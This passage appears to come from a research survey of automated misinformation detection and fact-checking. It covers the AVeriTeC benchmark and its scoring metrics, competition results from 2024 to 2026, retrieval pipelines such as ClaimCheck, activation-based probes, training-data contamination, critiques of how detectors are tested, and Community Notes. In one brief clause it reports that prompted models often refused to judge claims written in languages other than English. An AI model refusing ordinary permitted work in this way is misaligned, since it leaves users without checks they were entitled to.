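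Knowledge graphs store facts as links between entities, such as "Mira founded Acme", "Mira was born in Alder" and "Alder is in France". These links help when a claim depends on several facts. To check that Acme's founder was born in France, a program can follow the three links, even if the passage about Alder doesn't mention Acme. A program can therefore use a graph to check new combinations of known facts, but it can't check a claim about an event until someone adds the relevant link. Graphs are also poorly suited to checking quotations or claims about causes.

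Pavlíček and colleagues used a graph to suggest passages for the language model to read. For all 293 claims, the model received the same passages that dense retrieval and reranking had already chosen. This is weak evidence against graphs because the tiny stores left little room for improvement and the team did not build a graph of the full collections. In other comparisons they cite, graphs helped more when a question required more linked facts.

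The last option is a database of earlier fact-checks. The same hoax often comes back with new wording or in another language, and a detector that recognises it can reuse a journalist's verdict. Teams in the competition *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) had to retrieve fact-checked claims within and across languages. A database like this doesn't help with a claim that no one has checked before. A close match can also mislead, because a fact-check of "unemployment is rising" from 2020 doesn't settle whether the same sentence is true in 2026.

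### How AVeriTeC scores evidence and verdict together

Schlichtkrull and colleagues started from 8,000 fact-checking articles and discarded duplicates and pages they could not read. For each remaining claim, one annotator wrote questions, answered them from web sources and chose a verdict. A second annotator, who saw only the claim, questions and answers, also chose a verdict. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the claim was dropped if the new verdicts also disagreed. This check makes it likely that the evidence is enough to reach the verdict. The sources had to predate the claim, but Lu and Setiawan (2026) found in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* that some do not.

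The AVeriTeC score gives credit for a correct verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence. The original version compares the system's questions and answers with the annotators' by word overlap, using a measure called METEOR. An algorithm pairs each reference item with one of the system's items so that the total similarity is as high as possible. With n reference items and similarities s₁ to s_n, the evidence score is

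u = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n.

A claim earns 1 point if the verdict is correct and u is at least 0.25, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are three reference items and the system's best matches score 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15. Then u is the average, 0.27, and the verdict counts. If the system leaves out the item that scored 0.15, u drops to 0.22 and the claim earns 0 even if the verdict is right.

This measure was poor. When a second set of annotators worked on 100 of the claims, their evidence averaged only 0.22 against the first set's, below the pass mark. Two people can establish the same fact from different sources, but METEOR mostly measures overlap in wording. In the 2024 competition, its scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how well the evidence covered the reference. One system's evidence contradicted the figures in the reference but scored highly because the wording was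 similar.

For 2025 the organisers replaced the earlier metric with Ev2R, in which a language model breaks the reference evidence into individual facts and checks how many of them the retrieved evidence supports. A verdict counted only if that share was above one half. The correlation with people's coverage ratings rose to about 0.4, which still leaves a lot of room for error.

### The competitions from 2024 to 2026

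| Year | Test claims | Winner | Winning score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,214 text claims | TUDA_MAI | 63% | 11% |
| 2025 | 1,000 text claims | AIC CTU | 33% | 20% |
| 2026 | 352 claims with images | HUMANE | 55% | 11% |

The scores are not comparable between years. In 2025 the evidence measure was new, and teams had to use models with public weights that ran on one graphics card and took no more than a minute per claim on average. In 2026 the claims combined text with images, the evidence threshold was 0.3, and teams could again use commercial models.

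TUDA_MAI's 2024 system, InFact, used GPT-4o to split each claim into as many as ten questions, answer them from the store and give a verdict. The 2025 winner, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025), was simpler. It cut the web pages into chunks and used the claim itself as the only search query. It retrieved the 40 closest chunks and kept 10, favouring chunks that were close to the claim but different from one another. With the surrounding text, these came to about 60,000 characters. A single call to Qwen3-14B then produced the questions, answers and sources, and rated each possible verdict from 1 to 5. Ullrich and Drchal attribute their win mainly to giving the model long stretches of text instead of sentences, as the baseline did.

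The systems' success does not necessarily contradict the finding that searching for the claim alone works badly. The organisers had used the annotators' questions to fill the store, so they had done much of the hard searching before the systems started.

The result also depended heavily on the scoring method. Under the old word-overlap measure, AIC CTU's system would have scored 41% and the baseline 50%. In tests by Usmanova and colleagues, SANCTUARY, from the team that came third in 2025, was 71% accurate on AVeriTeC, compared with 61% for the winner. Those accuracy figures don't measure whether the systems found good evidence.

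*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 results. The winning team, HUMANE, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and alternated between asking questions and answering them. It also re-collected many of the web pages with better software, which gave it 24% more text about the claims. It finished only three claims ahead of the second team, ADA-AGGR. ADA-AGGR used its question-answering step only to choose images and found that removing that step made little difference.

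These results include a small test of the main argument for retrieval. Only 22 of the 2026 claims were published after January 2025, the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro. HUMANE scored 73% on them and 53% on the 330 earlier claims. With only 22 claims, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the system depended on seeing the events in training. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find.

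### ClaimCheck, a small model with live search

In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) tested how far retrieval can make up for a small model. Their system runs on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that fits on a consumer graphics card. Much of its design comes from DEFAME, which handles claims with images as well as text and uses GPT-4o to plan searches, read the results and search again.

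ClaimCheck gives the small model one limited task at a time:

1. Write web search queries for the claim.
2. Run them on Google.
3. Summarise what each article adds, and discard articles that don't help.
4. Combine the summaries into one analysis, and search again if something is missing.
5. Give a verdict with an explanation.

Each step adds to a report that the user can read. A claim takes 79 seconds on average on a consumer card.

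Putta and colleagues tested it on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. They measured plain verdict accuracy, so their figures can't be compared with the competition scores.

| System | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | None | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | None | 53.2% |
| DEFAME (GPT-4o) | Web search | 70.5% |
| InFact (GPT-4o) | AVeriTeC store | 72.4% |
| HerO (Llama 3.1 70B) | AVeriTeC store | 75.2% |
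| ClaimCheck (Qwen3-4B) | Web search | 76.4% |

Adding the search pipeline to the same model raised accuracy by 24.4 points. This is strong support for retrieval, but the no-evidence scores are a weak baseline. Since 61% of the development claims are refuted, a program that always answered "refuted" would have scored higher than all three models did without evidence. ClaimCheck beats that program by 15.4 points. It leads HerO by six claims out of 500, too few to show which is better.

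The pipeline still depends on how well the model reasons. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and on a sample of 100 claims ClaimCheck scored 75% with this feature on and 54% with it off. Turning it off only for the final verdict lowered the score by 10 points. ClaimCheck did no better with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 than with the small one, and it scored 67% with OpenAI's o4-mini, perhaps because Putta and colleagues wrote the prompts for Qwen3. Differences of a few points mean little on a sample this small.

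To prevent hindsight, ClaimCheck searched only for pages from before each claim's date. Lu and Setiawan cite evidence that search engines' date filters let later pages through, so some of the 76.4% may come from information that no one had at the time.

### When the sources are wrong or silent

Critics object that a detector that retrieves evidence inherits any mistakes in it. The web contains the misinformation the detector is supposed to catch, and a popular hoax may fill the first page of results. Quora and Reddit were among the most common sites in AVeriTeC's stores. Putta and colleagues acknowledge that ClaimCheck may find and summarise misleading pages if they rank highly.

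Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested how language models respond to false evidence. They asked each model for a verdict first without evidence, then after showing it passages that GPT-4o had altered to contradict the facts. DeepSeek-V3 judged 64% of the claims correctly without evidence and still judged 45% correctly after reading the false passages. For GPT-4o mini the share fell from 64% to 25%, and for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from 61% to 19%.

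A real search usually returns a mix of good and bad pages, so these figures probably overstate the damage in ordinary use. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family, and newer models may make fewer such errors. But the experiment resembles a search where a rumour is the only thing anyone has published.

Sun and colleagues also found the opposite failure. When a model was consistently wrong about a claim, accurate evidence corrected DeepSeek-V3 only 41% of the time and GPT-4o mini only 25%. This weakens the claim that an operator can update a detector just by updating its source. A detector that relies too much on its training can still miss a recent event, such as a resignation on Tuesday, although one that accepts every passage will repeat hoaxes.

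Irrelevant evidence can also reduce accuracy. Usmanova and colleagues gave two Llama models scientific abstracts, retrieved with BM25, for checking claims in ClimateCheck, a corpus of social media posts about climate. Accuracy dropped by 24 points for the smaller model and 19 for the larger. The posts share few words with the abstracts, so the search often returned the wrong papers. On AVeriTeC, the same procedure raised accuracy by 22 and 7 points, respectively.

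One reply is to filter sources. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues built AVeriTeC, they compiled a list of known misleading websites and warned annotators when a search result came from one. They did not ban these sites, because showing that a claim started on an untrustworthy site can be part of checking it, and 85 answers relied on a flagged source. Such a list can include harmless sites by mistake, and it misses misleading sites created after it was compiled. It also doesn't catch errors in honest newspapers.

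The other common reply is that a detector should abstain when its evidence is weak. Pavlíček and colleagues tried this with automatic checks in their pipeline. For example, a "refuted" verdict needed at least one passage that the model itself had rated as refuting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. The checks lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC by six points. But abstaining on a false claim lowers accuracy as much as calling the claim true. An operator who would rather miss a false claim than wrongly label a true one might accept that loss.

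Current systems are bad at judging when to abstain. On claims correctly labelled "not enough evidence", the 2024 winner scored 12%, no system scored above 10% in 2025, and HUMANE scored zero in 2026. The label is rare, at 4% of the 2025 test claims, so a system loses little by never using it. Papelo, which came fifth in 2024, barred its model from giving this verdict because the model gave it too often. That may be sensible in a competition, but it is risky for a detector meant for new claims. AVeriTeC takes its claims from published fact-checks, and journalists have usually found an answer by the time they publish. In the first hours after an event, "not enough evidence" is likely to be the right verdict much more often.

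## The view that a large language model already knows enough

Some researchers conclude that a detector can often skip retrieval, because a large language model has learned enough in pre-training to judge most claims. Retrieval can also make a detector worse. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It labelled 51 correctly with no evidence and 24 with poorly retrieved evidence. With the annotators' own evidence it labelled 55 correctly, only four more than with none.

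The first argument for this view is that pre-training text covers much of the public web, while a labelled corpus usually holds thousands or tens of thousands of items. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had models from three families write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the statements against Wikipedia and selected web sources. The sources supported 68.4% of the sampled statements, contradicted about 1%, and could not settle the other 30.5%, which may be obscure facts or plausible inventions. The test was easier than detection in one respect, because the models chose which statements to make, while a detector has to judge whatever claim it is given.

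The other argument is that a prompted model can't overfit to a fake-news dataset because it isn't fine-tuned on one. A classifier trained on ISOT can succeed by recognising Reuters copy, but a general-purpose model hasn't been trained to treat that style as a sign of truth. A prompted model also doesn't have to wait for search results, and a hoax that fills the first page of them can't mislead it.

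### Prompts, examples and labels

In zero-shot prompting, the user gives the model an instruction and a claim, and the model writes a verdict. Its weights don't change, so any knowledge it applies to the claim comes from its earlier training. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled examples to the prompt. These add almost no facts about the world, but they can show the model how a corpus's labels separate real from fake, for instance how they treat satire. The user can also ask the model to reason in writing before it answers.

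In *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2024) tried these methods on GPT-3.5, now several generations old. They compared it with a fine-tuned BERT on the Weibo21 and GossipCop corpora, using test items that were newer than the training items. The scores are macro-F1.

| Method | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.676 | 0.568 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot with written reasoning | 0.677 | 0.666 |
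| GPT-3.5, four examples | 0.725 | 0.697 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples with written reasoning | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| BERT with GPT-3.5 as adviser | 0.784 | 0.790 |

The next generation of models also did badly on a harder task. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could reproduce PolitiFact's six-level ratings without search. Their macro-F1 scores were between about 0.1 and 0.3, compared with at most 0.17 for uniform guessing, and models built to reason at length did little better.

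A developer can instead fine-tune the language model on labelled news. This usually raises its score on that corpus, but it can bring back the dependence on training data that prompting avoids. If recognising Reuters copy is enough to predict the label, the model may learn to rely on that instead of on facts about the events, even if those facts are still in its weights. Dell'Oglio and colleagues make the same point about tuned language models. In their ten-dataset comparison, prompted models scored below specialised detectors on familiar corpora but needed far less labelled data.

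### The language model as adviser

Hu and colleagues proposed keeping the small classifier and giving it the large model's reasons as input. They had noticed that GPT-3.5 often gave a sensible analysis but the wrong verdict. For each news item, they asked it for one analysis of the wording and another based on common sense. For example, the first might mention an urgent tone that spreads panic, and the second might mention that an official is unlikely to have six wives.

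BERT encoders turn the item and each analysis into vectors, and an attention mechanism relates the item's words to those of each analysis. Another network predicts how useful each analysis is. Its training labels mark an analysis as useful if GPT-3.5's verdict was correct. The classifier's input is a weighted sum of the item's vector and the two analysis vectors. Hu and colleagues also trained a cheaper version to imitate these combined vectors without calling GPT-3.5. It scored 0.771 on Weibo21 and 0.778 on GossipCop.

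Hu and colleagues left factual analyses out of the adviser because, in a sample of GPT-3.5's analyses, the model did worst when it argued from specific facts, with a macro-F1 of about 0.63 on both corpora. For example, one fake item reported that a party congress had allowed people to marry at 18. GPT-3.5 called it real, wrongly stating that Chinese law already set the marriage age at 18. The adviser therefore supplied only analyses based on common sense and style, and the classifier that weighed them still learned from one corpus's labels.

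### Reading a verdict from the activations

A model's written answer may not reflect all the relevant information it holds. As the model processes a claim, each of its layers produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. If true and false claims tend to produce different activations, a small classifier can use that difference to judge a claim without relying on the written answer.

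Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Fact-Checking*, look for a single "falsehood direction" in these activations:

1. Take a claim and append a question asking whether it is true or false. Make two copies, one answered "true" and one answered "false".
2. Run both copies through the frozen model and record the activations at the last token of each.
3. Average the activations over all the "true" copies and all the "false" copies, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the direction v.
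4. Run each claim through the model again without the question, record its activations h, and measure how far they lie along v.
5. Train a small neural network to turn that measurement into a verdict, using labelled claims.

The measurement in step 4 is

s = (h · v) / |v|.

Barcelos and colleagues repeat this for every layer and keep the layer that works best on claims set aside for this choice. For each corpus, they use 200 labelled claims for training and choosing the layer, and 100 for testing.

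The method was tested on 11 small models, of 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and on three corpora: LIAR, AVeriTeC and FACTors, a large collection of claims from fact-checking reports. On LIAR and FACTors, it was generally more accurate than prompting the same models. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy rose from 57% to 79% on one corpus and from 63% to 69% on the other (the paper's text and table disagree on which is which). On AVeriTeC, larger models did not gain this advantage, and Gemma-3-12B scored 69% with the method and 72% with a plain prompt. Each figure is based on 100 test claims, so its margin of error is about nine points.

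The direction transfers moderately well between similar corpora. When Barcelos and colleagues computed it on FACTors and applied it to LIAR, or the reverse, accuracy was about 5–10% lower than in-distribution. These are relative drops, so a detector at 75% would fall to between 67% and 71%. Directions computed on AVeriTeC were less stable: accuracy fell by up to 20% on FACTors, while on LIAR it barely changed for some models and rose a little for others. Barcelos and colleagues attribute this instability to AVeriTeC's labels, which depend on outside evidence, and to its wide range of topics.

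The direction probably does not measure knowledge of the facts. The two copies in step 1 contain the same claim and differ only in the answer, so v captures the difference between answering "true" and answering "false". The labels in step 5 link v to actual truth, but they can carry shortcuts specific to a corpus. The smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, reached 65% on LIAR and 67% on FACTors, although its prompted answers were close to chance. A model that small can store few facts about politics, so its activations may reflect how false claims in those corpora are worded. If so, the method is closer to text-only detection than its name suggests.

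Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, comparing 18 methods on nine corpora. Their own method, INTRA, combines activations from all of a claim's tokens and from several middle layers. They trained it only on statements derived from PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The table shows ROC-AUC scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5.

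| Corpus | Prompt only | Prompt with search results | INTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities ("The city of Zürich is in Switzerland") | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.990 |
| PopQA | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.893 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.629 | 0.744 | 0.667 |
| X-Fact (fact-checked claims in 25 languages) | 0.519 | 0.733 | 0.571 |
| Average of all nine | 0.747 | 0.777 | 0.777 |

INTRA matches the prompted model with search on average, and in a timing test on another model it took 56 milliseconds per claim instead of 950. But search helped the prompted Llama only on AVeriTeC and X-Fact, the two corpora of claims that people had made and journalists had checked. On the other seven, mostly template sentences and statements written by language models, search made no difference or slightly hurt performance. The gap on real claims may be somewhat inflated, because the search could return the published fact-checks and prompted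 models often refused to judge claims in languages other than English. Even so, INTRA's advantage is smallest on real claims, the kind a misinformation detector would need to judge.

An older method based on a similar difference between averages did even worse on unfamiliar material. It scored 0.999 on Cities, where its inventors first tested it, but 0.516 on X-Fact.

### Newer models without search

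Claude Opus 4.8 judged 51 of 63 claims correctly (81%), far above earlier models such as GPT-4o, which scored 53% without evidence in the ClaimCheck tests. The samples differ, and the margin of error on 63 claims is about ten points either way, but the gain is too large to dismiss. On 55 climate posts from ClimateCheck, the same Claude model reached 69%. Some of that accuracy may come from the wording of the posts, since Usmanova and colleagues found that a small fine-tuned classifier reading only the posts was right 62% of the time on the full test set.

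GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, showed a different weakness. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared the model's ratings of how misleading claims were with PolitiFact's verdicts. The model caught 91% of the false and mostly false claims but cleared only 66% of the true and mostly true ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.725. Because false and mostly false claims also made up 91% of the sample, these figures imply that 58% of the claims the model cleared were false or mostly false. The study used GPT-5.4 as a measuring tool and wasn't designed to isolate its memory, so it is weaker evidence about parametric knowledge than the Claude result.

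Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and the scores may understate what a prompted model can now do.

### When the answer was in the training text

A 2026 model was probably trained on many of the published fact-checks of AVeriTeC's claims, so its score may come partly from recall. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared the evidence in it with the evidence in the journalists' article. By one measure, the average similarity for Gemini 3.0 Pro was 67% on AVeriTeC and 58% on claims from the last quarter of 2025, after the model's January 2025 cutoff.

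A supporter can reply that remembering a fact-check is a legitimate way to judge a claim. A model that recognises an old hoax does the same job as a database of earlier fact-checks, though it gives the user no source to inspect. That is a fair reason to use such a model, but a high score on old claims isn't evidence that it will judge new ones well.

### When the claim is newer than the model

After its cutoff, a language model without search is no better placed than a text-only detector to know that a minister has resigned.

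In *VeriTaS*, a benchmark that adds new fact-checked claims every quarter, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) compared how models without web search did on claims from before and after their training cutoffs. Claims and verdicts are rated from −1 (compromised) to 1 (intact), and the score is the mean squared error. The models' average error rose from about 0.6 before their cutoffs to above 0.8 after them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. A detector that always answered 0, meaning complete uncertainty, would have an error of 1 if every claim were rated −1 or 1, and less if some ratings fell in between, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been only slightly better than such a detector after its cutoff. Later claims can also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory, and He and colleagues describe the evidence from other studies as mixed, with one finding no abrupt drop in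 performance at the cutoff.

Checking a new claim doesn't always require new facts. A study by He and colleagues collected 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025 and flagged those for which the evidence a model produced from memory closely matched the journalists' evidence on three measures. The share was 17% for GPT-5.2, whose cutoff was August 2025, and as high as 29% for a Qwen model with an unknown cutoff. One claim from December 2025 was about an English town cancelling its fireworks because of a walrus, which had happened in 2022.

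Another flagged claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The models could work out from his birth year, 2006, and the minimum age of 30 for senators that he would be too young to serve. This makes the announcement unlikely, but an ineligible person can still announce a campaign. Background knowledge often provides a good estimate of whether a recent event is plausible, but not a report of what happened.

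Frequent retraining narrows the gap between a model's knowledge and current events but can't close it. If a developer releases a model every six months, each three months after its cutoff, users always have one that is between three and nine months behind. Search narrows the gap much further. In the 2026 results of *LiveNewsBench*, which tests models on recent news, models scored low without internet access, including those that do well on older question sets. With its official search tool, GPT-5.2 answered 90% correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own search tool answered 40%. The test did not control how much either tool searched, so the difference in scores may not be due to the models alone.

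Once a detector searches, it again depends on retrieved evidence, but its stored knowledge can still make the search more efficient. In a study by He and colleagues, Gemini 3.0 Pro switched to a new search angle 1.22 times per claim when it could supply much of the evidence from memory, and 1.54 times when it could not.

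## The view that no general detector can replace human judgement

Some researchers doubt that any general detector can determine what is misinformation, however it is trained and whatever evidence it uses. They argue that published tests have little in common with the work platforms do, and that people disagree about what "misinformation" covers. They think software should help people find and research claims, but people should make the final judgement.

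Much of the evidence about testing comes from *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2025), a review of 248 papers on automated detection. Xiao and Mayer concluded that fully automated methods have "limited efficacy" against misinformation written by people.

### What the 248 papers tested

Xiao and Mayer began with 23 highly cited surveys and the papers those surveys cite, and added the most-cited results of Google Scholar searches. After removing off-topic papers they had 219, and they then added 29 from four leading computer security conferences. The papers date from 2009 to 2024. Because citation counts favour older work, they also looked for papers with many citations per year.

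One reader went through the collection three times, recording what each detector claimed to detect, what it actually classified and how its developers tested it. For 87 of the papers, the team also recorded the data, features and models. Two people independently coded 30 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was above 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

About 70% of the papers that report performance claim over 80% accuracy on at least one task, but Xiao and Mayer argue that many of those tasks differ from the ones a platform needs done. Every detector of whole articles relied on proxies for falsehood, such as emotional wording or resemblance to known rumours. About 60% of the papers on single claims also relied on proxies, such as the source's reputation or the replies to a post. A writer who knows the proxy can avoid it. In the only paper on whole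 articles that tested this, a style-based detector's accuracy fell from over 80% to about 50%.

The data were also not a fair sample of what users post on platforms. About half the papers on claims used LIAR or other PolitiFact ratings, and 44% of those on articles used public corpora released years before the research began. The other papers on articles built their own corpora, for example by paying people to invent false stories, altering true ones, or combining reputable news with satire.

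Many tests were too close to the training data. In 42% of the papers on detecting misinformation in articles, researchers trained a detector on a topic such as the 2016 American election and tested it on other texts about the same topic. One detector of misinformation websites learned from a list on which every reliable site was still online but only 34% of the misinformation sites were, so it could score well by recognising dead sites. Fewer than 10% of all the papers reported tests on current data, and fewer than 5% reported tests in real time. Performance dropped steeply in the few real-time tests.

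### Three replications

Xiao and Mayer then reran three published detectors from highly cited papers whose code and data they could obtain. This requirement severely limited their choice, since fewer than 30% of their attempts to get both succeeded.

The first detector, which Nasir and colleagues published in 2021, is a neural network that classifies news articles from their text. Xiao and Mayer reproduced its near-perfect score on the ISOT dataset, where all the real articles come from Reuters. They then collected 100 new articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times* in May 2023. In a second version of each set, they made half the articles false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, while keeping the outlet's style.

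| Test set | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "true" |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 0.995 | 0.48 |
| FA-KES (news about the Syrian war) | 0.521 | 0.53 |
| Reuters, unaltered | 0.727 | 1.00 |
| Reuters, half altered | 0.507 | 0.50 |
| *New York Times*, unaltered | 0.673 | 1.00 |
| *New York Times*, half altered | 0.492 | 0.50 |

On the half-altered *New York Times* set, the detector labelled 74% of the false articles and 71% of the true ones as true, so it barely distinguished between them. On the Reuters set, it labelled almost everything false. Xiao and Mayer take this as a sign that house style affects the verdicts, but the Reuters figures are inconsistent. If the detector labelled all 50 untouched articles in the half-altered set false, it can't also have been right about 73% of the original 100.

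The altered articles are a hard test for any detector that reads only the text, because a wrong statistic in a Reuters story looks just like a right one. The result is good evidence that the detector doesn't check facts, but weaker evidence about how it handles ordinary hoaxes, whose style may well differ from a news agency's.

The second detector, TrollMagnifier, looks for Reddit accounts that behave like known Russian trolls. Xiao and Mayer reproduced its results but found that only one of its six features gave accuracy consistently above 0.6. That feature counts an account's comments on posts where known trolls had also commented. The detector therefore needs a list of known trolls for every new campaign and can't recognise a new kind of behaviour, as its developers acknowledged.

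The third, by Baly and colleagues, rates the reliability and political bias of 1,066 news websites using their articles, Wikipedia pages, social media accounts, traffic and web addresses. Articles and Wikipedia pages alone worked about as well as all the features together on 11 of 12 test sets, so the detector was in effect another text classifier.

Xiao and Mayer could run only the first of the three on new data. Their replications therefore give one direct example of poor generalisation and two examples of detectors that do something simpler than their descriptions suggest.

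### Different corpora, different questions

Even a perfect result on one corpus would not settle what counts as fake news. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) describes a review of 34 earlier works that used "fake news" to mean six different things, including satire, advertising and political propaganda. A detector moved from one corpus to another may therefore be tested against a different definition as well as on different text.

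Satire is the clearest case. Shu and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection on Social Media*, define fake news as news that is intentionally and verifiably false. This definition excludes satire, but they note that other papers include it because its content is untrue. Horne and Adali (2017), in *This Just In*, treated satire as a separate category and removed opinion pieces. They also found that fake news resembles satire more than it resembles real news. A detector trained to flag fake news will therefore probably flag satire too, and whether that counts as an error depends on how the corpus labels satire.

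Intent causes a similar problem. *A Survey of Fake News* (Zhou and Zafarani, 2018) defines fake news broadly as false news, and narrowly as intentionally false news published by a news outlet. Most corpora fit only the broad definition. Their labels come from fact-checkers, who mostly ignore intent because it is hard to establish, as *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021) explains, so an honest mistake and a deliberate lie get the same label. This weakens the defence that text-only detectors estimate a writer's intent, because the labels they learn from seldom record it.

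Half-truths are even harder for detectors to judge. PolitiFact's six ratings measure how accurate a statement is, while FEVER's three labels depend only on whether Wikipedia supports or refutes it. Suppose a mayor says, "Crime fell by 10% after I took office." The figure is right, but crime began falling two years before the mayor took office. PolitiFact might rate this "half true". If Wikipedia gives the same figure, an annotator following FEVER's rules could label the claim "supported".

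Researchers usually reduce both corpora to two labels so that they can train a detector on one and test it on the other. If they count "half true" as real, the mayor's claim is real in both corpora, and the detector never learns that it is misleading. If they count "half true" as fake, the claim is fake in one corpus and real in the other. In a set with 100 statements at each of PolitiFact's six ratings, switching "half true" from real to fake changes 100 of the 600 labels, so a detector that is perfect under one rule is only 83% accurate under the other.

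FEVER's "not enough information" label has no counterpart among PolitiFact's ratings. If researchers drop the claims with that label, the detector never learns to withhold a verdict. If they count them as false, it learns to reject claims just because Wikipedia doesn't cover them.

Disagreement between reference sites can be much larger. Xiao and Mayer cite a study in which the share of misinformation in one collection of 2016 election news ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on which site supplied the labels. The sites at those extremes must disagree about at least 38% of the items, so a detector that perfectly reproduced one site's labels would be at most 62% accurate when scored against the other's. Both sites label the same texts, so in Ben-David and colleagues' bound the divergence d is zero and λ is at least 0.38. Making the texts look more alike therefore cannot help. Sikosana (2026),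 in *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?*, cites separate evidence that labelling policy affects cross-dataset scores.

The philosopher Adrian Yee goes further in *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation* (2025), arguing that communities judge misinformation by their own standards, which change over time. A larger fixed training set would still go out of date, and Yee considers it unethical to shape people's standards to suit the model, so the remaining option is to keep sampling new judgements. Even then, Yee concludes, the model would be a kind of recommender system that predicts what a community would reject, not a "literal truth detector".

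This argument is convincing for satire, slanted statistics and missing context, but much less so for a claim such as "the minister has resigned", which is true or false under any of these definitions. Leaving the decision to people does not remove the disagreement either, because two fact-checkers can also differ on what counts as misinformation. But people can choose a standard, explain it and answer for the result.

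### Language models and the survey

Xiao and Mayer left a full discussion of detection with large language models to future work, partly because outsiders could not inspect the leading models' code. This is a large gap in 2026. Their complaint about proxies applies to a classifier trained on ISOT, but not to a system that retrieves evidence, such as ClaimCheck. A prompt can also state which definition to use, whereas a fine-tuned classifier has to learn it from its labels.

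Their criticisms of how detectors are tested still apply, because even AVeriTeC's claims are not a representative sample of what people post, and the answers may have been in a recent model's training data.

### Ranking claims for people to check

Another reply is that a detector can be useful without giving the final verdict. It can rank claims so that people can check those at the top. Xiao and Mayer themselves recommend more research on this approach, called triage.

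Triage makes false alarms much less harmful. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, 100 of them false, a detector that classified 98% of each kind correctly flagged 296, most of them wrongly. If people review those 296 before the platform labels any, they find 98 of the 100 false posts by reading 3% of the total.

Triage still needs a detector that generalises to new topics. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts on a new topic are false, and the detector correctly classifies only 70% of true posts and 70% of false posts. It flags 3,040 posts to catch 70 false ones. Only 2.3% of the posts sent to reviewers are false, compared with 1% if they picked posts at random. The other 30 false posts are never reviewed, so nobody learns that the detector missed them.

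Fact-checkers could use help from automated tools. Arya, Yenne and Kumar write in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (2026) that a verdict can take hours or days, because checkers consult primary sources, interview experts and go through editorial review. Fact-checkers also choose claims without a formal process. Arya and colleagues cite a finding that only 6.5% of claims matched between Snopes and PolitiFact from 2016 to 2022.

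Their own system, RealTiCheck, combines language models with web search and lets users set how much of the evidence must support a claim before the system marks it "supported". They compared its verdicts with those of seven professional fact-checkers on recent claims. At a threshold of 75%, the precision of "supported" verdicts was 0.88. An editor could use that setting to put aside the claims marked "supported" and send the rest to staff, but about one in eight of the claims put aside would be wrongly marked. A threshold of 25% gave a better balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims.

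### Who does the work in 2026

On X, software now writes most of the published corrections, called notes, and people decide which ones appear. Users can ask for a note on a post, and other users or AI programs propose one. DiResta (2026) explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that the note appears only if enough raters with differing perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own program, Community Writer, produces 52% of the notes that raters select as helpful.

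There are now too few raters. DiResta and colleagues (2026), in *Briefing*, found that 88% of notes lacked enough ratings for a decision. In June, X's six AI accounts generated about 240,000 drafts, and raters found about 3,600 of them helpful. Raters' approval also measures agreement, so a correct note on a divisive subject may not win approval.

Meta paid professional fact-checkers and used software to find near-copies of images and text they had already judged. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace this programme with user-written notes, starting in the United States. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that Meta's work with fact-checkers there could end. Meta's Oversight Board urged it to keep both fact-checkers and notes, according to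 *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026).

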